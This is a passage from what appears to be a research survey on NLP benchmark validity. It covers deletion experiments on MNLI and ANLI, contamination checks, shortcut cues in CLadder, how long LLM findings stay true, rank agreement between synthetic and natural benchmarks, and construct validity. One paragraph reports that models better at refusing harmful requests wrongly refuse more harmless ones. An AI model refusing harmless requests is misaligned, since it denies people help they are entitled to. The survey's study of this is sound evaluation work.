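| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
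| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning first | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

ANLI (Adversarial NLI) is a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, so it has fewer of the usual cues. The models that answer directly kept between 36% and 72% of their performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. The two OLMo models had similar results despite their different sizes. Grok 4.7 is the exception, but its figures come from only 400 items per task.

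These shares show what a model can still do once better information is removed, not how often it uses a shortcut on intact sentences. Some of the remaining information is also legitimate evidence. If both sentences keep the same verbs in the same order, a reader might reasonably guess that one follows from the other. And ANLI was built from items that earlier models got wrong, so its inferences may depend more on nouns.

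Demonstrations did not help the models adapt to missing nouns. OLMo 3 32B stayed at 72% on noun-less MNLI items whether its five demonstrations were intact or also had their nouns removed. RoBERTa, by contrast, improved from 72.8% to 77.7% on noun-less items after fine-tuning on noun-less text. These results fit Si and colleagues' suggestion that demonstrations mostly identify a task instead of teaching it.

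### Familiar cues or remembered items?

MNLI is old and widely copied, so a prompted model might recognise an item even with words missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked this in several ways. They had Qwen3.8-27B guess a hidden word in each item. Excluding words it could copy from the other sentence, it succeeded about as often on ANLI as on MNLI. They also measured the probability OLMo 3 32B assigned to the rarest words in each item, which should be higher for familiar text. Two of the three ANLI test sets stood out, probably because their premises come from Wikipedia.

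The OLMo developers publish their pre-training data, so the researchers could also search it directly. They looked for 13-word sequences from the test items in the data for OLMo 2, the preceding generation. They found matches for 72% of the premises in the first ANLI test set but only 21% of those in MNLI. Long hypotheses from either benchmark rarely appeared. More of ANLI's source text was therefore in the data, yet the models kept less of their performance on ANLI.

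Within each dataset, items with exposed premises did not hold up better either. Of 80 comparisons between exposed and other items, seven showed a clear difference, some in each direction, where chance alone would produce about four. This is evidence against memorisation in the open models, but it covers only word-for-word copies, mostly of premises, which don't reveal the label.

If cues explain the result, performance should drop less on items that a classifier can label from the hypothesis alone, as long as the deletion leaves the cues in place. When nouns were deleted from MNLI, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on these items than on the rest. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes words such as "not" and "never", it lost more on these items than on the rest. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same reversal. The other five models did not show the full pattern, and GPT-4o lost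 9.2 points more on these items than on the rest when nouns were deleted.

The most direct test used 368 new items with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote most of the hypotheses, 168 in MNLI's style and 148 under instructions to avoid its best-known cues. The other 52 items paired earlier and later versions of Wikipedia sentences. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those whose labels matched the intended ones. Negation words appeared in 39% of the contradictions in the MNLI-style set and in none of those in the set written to avoid these cues.

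The table gives the share of above-chance performance that five of the models kept on these items.

| Model | Nouns deleted, MNLI style | Nouns deleted, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
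| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |

All eight prompted models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free items when the nouns were removed. The seven models also tested with only nouns and verbs all showed the opposite pattern. Memorisation cannot explain either result, because the items are new. A general difference in difficulty would not explain the reversal.

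The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, however, so they may have retained more useful nouns and verbs. Most items had a single annotator, and none of the annotators was a native English speaker. All eight models were tested on the same small set, so their agreement could reflect peculiarities of these items.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness to deletion on MNLI reflects shortcuts in the dataset more than memorised items, and tells us more about the benchmark than about the model. They accept that the hosted models, whose training data are secret, may have memorised MNLI. They do not claim that the models fail to understand the sentences. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on intact cue-free items, so they could draw the inference without the cue.

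Models can show the same robustness without using any cue if they already know the answers. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages, the models kept between 64% and 89% of their above-chance performance on yes-or-no questions after the researchers removed the passages. A simple classifier could not predict the answers from the wording of the questions, so the models most likely already knew the biology.

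### New questions from a public generator

Writing and checking new items takes time, while a program can produce any number of questions with known answers. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such generated questions solve the contamination problem, using CLadder as a case study. CLadder is a public generator from 2023 that makes yes-or-no questions about causes and effects. Each question describes which variables influence which, gives some probabilities and asks about an effect.

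People who take a drug may recover more often than people who don't because healthier people are more likely to take it, so a sound answer about the drug's effect has to adjust for prior health. However, a model can answer many CLadder questions correctly by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". That comparison is valid when nothing influences both the treatment and the outcome, but it nearly always works for these questions, even those that provide seven probabilities.

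Another question type concerns collider bias, a misleading correlation between two variables that appears when one looks only at cases selected by an effect they share. The program sets the answer based only on whether the question asks if one variable affects the other or if it does not. The question also includes a correlation, but the program never uses it to set the answer.

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features. These included the question's length, whether it contained certain phrases, and whether the first probability was larger than the second. The table compares the random forest with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026.

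| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 72.2% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 84.4% | 93.5% |

A classifier that does no causal reasoning can therefore match a strong language model that answers directly. The patterns are also easy to learn. Four open models that first scored between 52% and 64% all exceeded 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 public CLadder examples, and 94% after 16,000.

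Clarke and colleagues then removed the background conditions and the description of what influences what from the questions, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, which should have made the questions unanswerable, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy over repeated runs from 100% to about 0%.

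The researchers think current models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its data online. Their evidence undermines CLadder as a test of causal reasoning, but it supports this explanation less well. A model that had learned the generator's patterns should do best on collider bias, since the wording alone decides the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol did worst there when it reasoned first, and only GPT-5.5 with reasoning came close to the random forest, at 94.5%. On deterministic counterfactuals, the surface features were useless, yet the same reasoning models scored about 93% or 94%.

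The results of the deletions have other possible explanations too. A model may work out the missing causal structure from the story or from the choice of probabilities in the question. When the numbers are missing, it may guess from everyday knowledge, much as models answered BioASQ questions without the passages. GPT-5.2's sensitivity to one word is harder to explain away, but its overall accuracy rises from 76% to 92% when it reasons first, so that weakness may not extend to its reasoning mode.

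On CounterBench, a second benchmark of similar questions from another team, all the GPT models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%. Whatever helped them on CLadder did not help them here. But the random forest scored 79.1%, so surface patterns carried over from CLadder, and models that had learned those patterns should have benefited. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT models do not seem to rely on the features the random forest uses.

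New questions from a public generator thus prevent a model from remembering individual answers, but the model can still learn patterns in how the generator makes them. These patterns are hard to spot in advance. Clarke and colleagues note that an earlier analysis had ranked CLadder among the reasoning benchmarks least prone to such shortcuts.

They propose three remedies: make the generator faithful enough that its patterns also hold in the real world, keep the generator and its data private, or always report the score of a simple model trained on the public data. They doubt the first is achievable. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did something like the other two, keeping their new items private until publication and running a hypothesis-only classifier on them. They also deliberately varied the suspected cue, from which a researcher can learn more than from new items alone.

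### How long findings about models last

Models change quickly, so even a sound result may describe systems that few people still use. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend in effect size against model release date. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026.

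By this measure, 22 findings had expired (44%), 17 had weakened (34%), eight had persisted, and three had strengthened. Most of the expired findings concerned failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. In 2023, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake, but recent models rarely invent any.

None of the findings that Queen and Zou describe as expired, weakened or strengthened is about NLI or cues in benchmark datasets. The closest is that models prefer longer answers when they grade other models' work. Length is a surface feature that a grader should usually ignore, and this preference has weakened but not disappeared. Graders' preference for their own answers has grown stronger.

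The retest behind the 44% covers different findings and only recent models, so the figure does not estimate how many results on BERT-era shortcuts no longer hold. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that claims go out of date at different speeds. The number of counterexamples in MNLI will not change, because the dataset is fixed, and the results showing BERT's failures on HANS still hold for BERT. But the present-tense claim that language models rely on word overlap needs retesting on each generation of models.

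The deletion experiments are one such retest. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reproduced the published MNLI scores for RoBERTa and BERT to within 0.6 points, then found a weaker form of the effect in newer models. GPT-4o's 56% is more than three quarters of RoBERTa's 72%, well above the level at which Queen and Zou would call a finding expired. The preferences Si and colleagues measured are less likely to carry over, since even two versions of GPT-3 differed in whether they followed word overlap.

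## Whether synthetic and natural benchmarks rank models alike

Researchers often use a benchmark to choose between models, and for that purpose the models' ranking matters more than their exact scores. If a synthetic benchmark ranked models in the same order as a natural one, researchers could use it to compare new architectures and training methods without paying people to write data.

### Measuring agreement

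Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, introduced a measure of this called concurrence, which is the degree to which two benchmarks rank the same modelling approaches alike. A modelling approach is an architecture together with a training procedure. The researcher trains and tests every approach on benchmark *B*₁, does the same on *B*₂, and correlates the two lists of scores, *P*₁ and *P*₂:

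Concurrence(*B*₁, *B*₂) = corr(*P*₁, *P*₂)

This differs from the HANS experiments, which train a model on MNLI and then test it on a different dataset. A model trained on one question-answering benchmark often does badly on another, but the approach used to build it may still be the best one for both.

The usual correlation is Kendall's τ, which *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) defines by comparing the models two at a time. A pair of models is concordant if both benchmarks put the same one ahead, and discordant if they do not. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs among *n* models,

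τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

The scores in this example are invented.

| Model | Natural benchmark | Generated benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 35% |
| B | 70% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 45% |
| D | 90% | 95% |

Four models make six pairs. The benchmarks rank five pairs in the same order and reverse only B and C, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. It would be 1 if the rankings were identical and −1 if they were opposite. With so few models, reversing one pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.67.

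Other correlation measures give different values for the same scores. Spearman's ρ, which correlates the ranks, is 0.80, and Pearson's *r*, which correlates the scores themselves, is 0.85. Correlations from studies that use different measures are therefore not directly comparable.

### Tests of compositional generalisation

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) measured concurrence among tests of compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The tests used two generated datasets, SCAN and COGS, and two that people wrote, GeoQuery and Spider. In SCAN, a model must turn the command "turn left after jump twice" into the actions jump, jump, turn left. In GeoQuery and Spider, the model turns a question into a database query.

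The researchers divided each dataset into training and test sets in several ways. A length split, for instance, puts short examples in the training set and longer ones in the test set. The researchers made ten splits of synthetic data and eight of natural data. They trained six models on each split: two LSTMs, a Transformer without pre-training, the pre-trained models T5 and BART, and Neural-BTG, which was designed for compositional tasks.

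| Splits compared | Number of pairs | Average concurrence (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 28 | 0.54 |
| Both generated | 45 | 0.22 |
| One of each | 80 | 0.19 |

The agreement between rankings exceeded 0.7 for only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits. For comparison, when the researchers retrained the same approaches on the same split with different random seeds, the rankings agreed at an average of 0.76.

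A generated test therefore agreed poorly with the natural ones, but it agreed almost as poorly with other generated tests. The agreement among generated tests may be even lower than reported. The three averages imply an overall average of about 0.26, but Sun and colleagues report 0.22. The figures would match if the averages among generated splits and among natural splits included each split's agreement with itself. In that case, the average agreement between different generated splits would be only about 0.10.

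SCAN accounts for much of this result, since 28 of the 45 generated pairs compare two SCAN splits. Some of those splits hardly rank the models. On the split that tests "jump" in new combinations, T5 scored 95% and the other five approaches scored between 0% and 0.4%, so the order of those five is mostly noise. Sun and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained the low agreement and found almost no correlation between a pair's average accuracy and its concurrence (0.026). But an average can hide cases like the "jump" split, where one approach succeeds and the rest fail.

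They also considered three other explanations:

- **The kind of composition.** Splits of one dataset made in different ways agreed at 0.38 on average, and splits of different datasets made in the same way agreed at 0.32. The source of the data thus mattered slightly more than the kind of generalisation. Length splits of the four datasets agreed at only 0.16.
- **Familiar words.** A pre-trained model may already know words that a split deliberately leaves out of training. When the researchers replaced such words in COGS with random strings, T5's accuracy fell from 83% to 48%, while the Transformer without pre-training stayed at about 56%. The changed splits agreed only slightly better with the other splits (0.26, up from 0.25).
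- **The task.** SCAN is about following directions, and the other datasets are about turning sentences into formal meanings or queries. But NACS, a reversed version of SCAN, also agreed poorly with SCAN on everything except length.

The higher agreement between natural splits is limited evidence for human-written data, because it may instead come from the similarity of the tasks. The two natural datasets, GeoQuery and Spider, are both about querying databases, and the researchers took all eight splits from one earlier study that had divided both datasets in the same four ways.

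### Question answering

Liu and colleagues found much higher agreement. They used 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020 to compare 32 benchmarks on which a model answers a question by selecting words from a passage. Half the approaches used large pre-trained models such as BERT, and half were older networks. The reference point was SQuAD, a benchmark of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages.

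| How the questions were made | Benchmark | Concurrence with SQuAD (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote them | QAMR | 0.94 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.92 |
| | NewsQA | 0.87 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.84 |
| | DROP | 0.77 |
| A program removed a word or name from natural text | Children's Book Test, names | 0.88 |
| | LAMBADA | 0.85 |
| | CNN | 0.82 |
| | ReCoRD | 0.79 |

The human-written benchmarks rank models similarly, even though DROP requires arithmetic and HotpotQA requires combining facts from several places. Fill-in-the-blank questions take very little effort to create, and their rankings match nearly as closely, but their passages are still natural text.

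Fully generated benchmarks gave mixed results. In bAbI, a program simulates a small world and generates questions about it, such as "Where is Mary?" On its simplest task, with 900 training examples, 18 of the 20 approaches scored 100%, so the task could not reproduce their ranking on SQuAD. One of the two that failed was SpanBERT-large, the second-best approach on SQuAD.

The researchers then tried to build a generated benchmark that would agree with SQuAD. Their first attempt, FuzzySyntheticQA, has passages of 150 random words. Each question is made by scrambling the words around the answer and replacing some with related words, so a model only has to find the closest match. Among the ten older approaches, the published scores give a concurrence with SQuAD of about 0.78. But pre-training did not help on this benchmark, and RoBERTa-large, one of the best approaches on SQuAD, scored 0.5%.

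A program builds WikidataSyntheticQA by stringing together facts from the Wikidata knowledge base, such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur", and blanking out part of a related fact. To fill the blank, a model may need to know that an entity has two names, that "employer" is the reverse of "employee", or that NASA is a space agency. Based on the published scores, the benchmark's concurrence with SQuAD is about 0.86, as high as that of many human-written benchmarks.

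Part of this agreement was easy to achieve. All ten pre-trained approaches beat all ten older ones on SQuAD, so a benchmark that separated the two groups but ordered each one at random would still average a concurrence of about 0.53. WikidataSyntheticQA also ranked models similarly within each group, with a concurrence of about 0.78 among the older approaches and 0.82 among the pre-trained ones. But Liu and colleagues designed it after seeing which generated benchmarks had failed to match SQuAD. Its results show that a benchmark can be built to reproduce a known ranking, but they don't show whether researchers can tell in advance that a new benchmark will do so. Using a smaller natural benchmark may be a safer way to save effort, since training on 20,000 of SQuAD's 88,000 examples gave a concurrence of 0.94 with the full set.

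The two studies differ in method as well as subject. Liu and colleagues used ordinary random splits, while most of Sun and colleagues' splits deliberately make the test data differ from the training data. Liu and colleagues also compared twenty approaches from four years of rapid progress, which are easier to rank consistently than the six that Sun and colleagues compared.

More recent results on long documents are closer to Sun and colleagues' findings. *HELMET* (2024) compared 35 language models on generated and realistic tasks, and none of the generated tasks reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.8 with the realistic ones. Most models scored either near 100% or near zero on the simplest generated task, finding one sentence hidden among unrelated essays, which gave it the same weakness as bAbI. *MMLongBench* (2025) tested 46 models that process both images and text, and likewise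 found no strong overall correlation between such search tasks and other long-document tasks.

### Questions written by language models

Questions written by a language model may have incorrect answers, unlike data generated from a grammar or template. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had language models write questions about passages from 12 existing datasets, then tested 13 models on both these questions and the datasets' human-written ones.

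The study's overall correlation of 0.743 is a Pearson correlation between accuracy scores, with one point for each combination of model and dataset. It therefore does not measure how well the rankings agree, and some of the correlation may arise because certain datasets are harder for every model. The table also gives Spearman correlations between the model rankings.

| Model that wrote the questions | Accuracy, multiple choice (*r*) | Ranking, multiple choice (ρ) | Ranking, open-ended (ρ) |
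|---|---|---|---|
| Five models combined | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Agreement depends heavily on which model writes the questions. GPT-4.1-mini put so much detail into its questions that nearly every model answered them correctly. Agreement was also generally lower when models had to write an answer instead of choosing one.

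Llama 4 Maverick had reworded most of the human-written questions in the comparison so that they made sense without the passage, and had added wrong options. This may have favoured the same model when it wrote new questions, though Majurski and Matuszek report that using other models for the rewording changed little. They also generated questions from textbooks to imitate part of MMLU-Pro, a harder exam-style benchmark, and the rankings agreed at 0.83. They checked 120 of these questions by hand and found nine that were faulty or had a wrong answer.

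van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, found that agreement depends on what the researcher is comparing. They studied systems that search a set of documents and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. For each of four datasets, GPT-4o wrote 100 questions. The researchers ranked systems on these and on about 100 human-written questions, using several measures of answer quality.

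The two rankings mostly agreed when only the search settings varied. Average τ was 0.84 with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference answer, and 0.67 with a score for similarity of meaning. When the search stayed fixed and the model that wrote the answers varied, agreement was inconsistent and τ was sometimes negative.

van Elburg and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-4o's questions were simpler and more specific than real users' questions, which may affect answering models more than search settings. GPT-4o was also one of the models under comparison, so the questions may have suited its style. Each experiment ranked only four or five systems, however, and the search settings were easy to rank because retrieving more text usually helped. The two studies also do not conflict as much as they seem to, since Majurski and Matuszek averaged over 12 datasets and had their highest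 agreement on multiple-choice questions, which this study did not use.

### What agreement leaves out

None of these correlations shows whether a model relies on a particular shortcut. If every model lost 40 points on counterexamples, their order would not change and τ would still be 1. The five models that Tu and colleagues fine-tuned rank in the same order on MNLI and HANS, yet each scores at least 12 points lower on HANS.

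Two benchmarks may rank models alike because the same shortcut works on both. FuzzySyntheticQA tests only approximate word matching, and it ranked the older question-answering models much as SQuAD did. Liu and colleagues point out that word overlap with the passage is often enough to answer questions in benchmarks of this kind.

*Benchmark^2* (2026) treats agreement with other benchmarks as a sign of quality. It scores a benchmark by its average rank correlation (τ) with others in the same field and counts anything below 0.4 as low. By that standard, a challenge set that ranked models differently because it exposed a shortcut would look like a bad benchmark.

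Safety testing shows how it can be useful for benchmarks to rank models differently. Some safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to score worse at answering harmless ones. Researchers had introduced the second kind of test to catch this failure, because refusing too readily can raise a model's score on the first kind.

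But disagreement can also come from features of a test that are unrelated to its purpose. In the same study, benchmarks that shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice, tended to rank models alike, and sharing a format had about twice as strong an effect as testing the same ability. Familiarity with the task is another possible cause. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that two mathematics benchmarks ranked models differently at first but agreed much more closely once each model had adapted to the task.

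Tests for spurious correlations also give conflicting results. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the methods that best reduced reliance on such correlations on one benchmark did poorly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem being solved. Similarly, HANS and PAWS-QQP scores changed differently as models grew, even though both sets target word overlap.

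### What a test must show

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the extent to which a score supports a claim about an ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and recommended ways to establish construct validity. The table applies six of their recommendations to a test of whether a model relies on word overlap.

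| Recommendation | For a test of word overlap |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | Specify whether the claim concerns complete overlap or any high degree of it |
| Measure only that | Include equally short and unusual sentences that share few words |
| Use representative items | Cover many constructions, not only a few templates |
| Check for earlier exposure | Search the training data for the items, or write new ones |
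| Report uncertainty | Repeat the training with several random seeds |
| Analyse the errors | Check that they follow word overlap and not sentence length or difficulty |

Researchers should also justify their choice of task and compare their results with those of other tests. Agreement between tests of the same ability is called convergent validity. *BenchBrowser* (2026) found that choosing items on the right topic does not guarantee convergent validity, because such items sometimes reversed the models' ranking.

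Discriminant validity requires a test's results to agree less with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability. Concurrence studies that look only for high correlations do not check this. Desai and colleagues found that knowledge and reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with each other as with benchmarks of their own kind. A generated reasoning test could therefore agree with a natural one simply because stronger models do better on both. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Many BBQ questions cannot be answered, and a model that reasons badly can choose the same wrong option as a biased one.

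Bean and colleagues report that 53.4% of benchmark papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, 35.2% compared it with others that measure something similar, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
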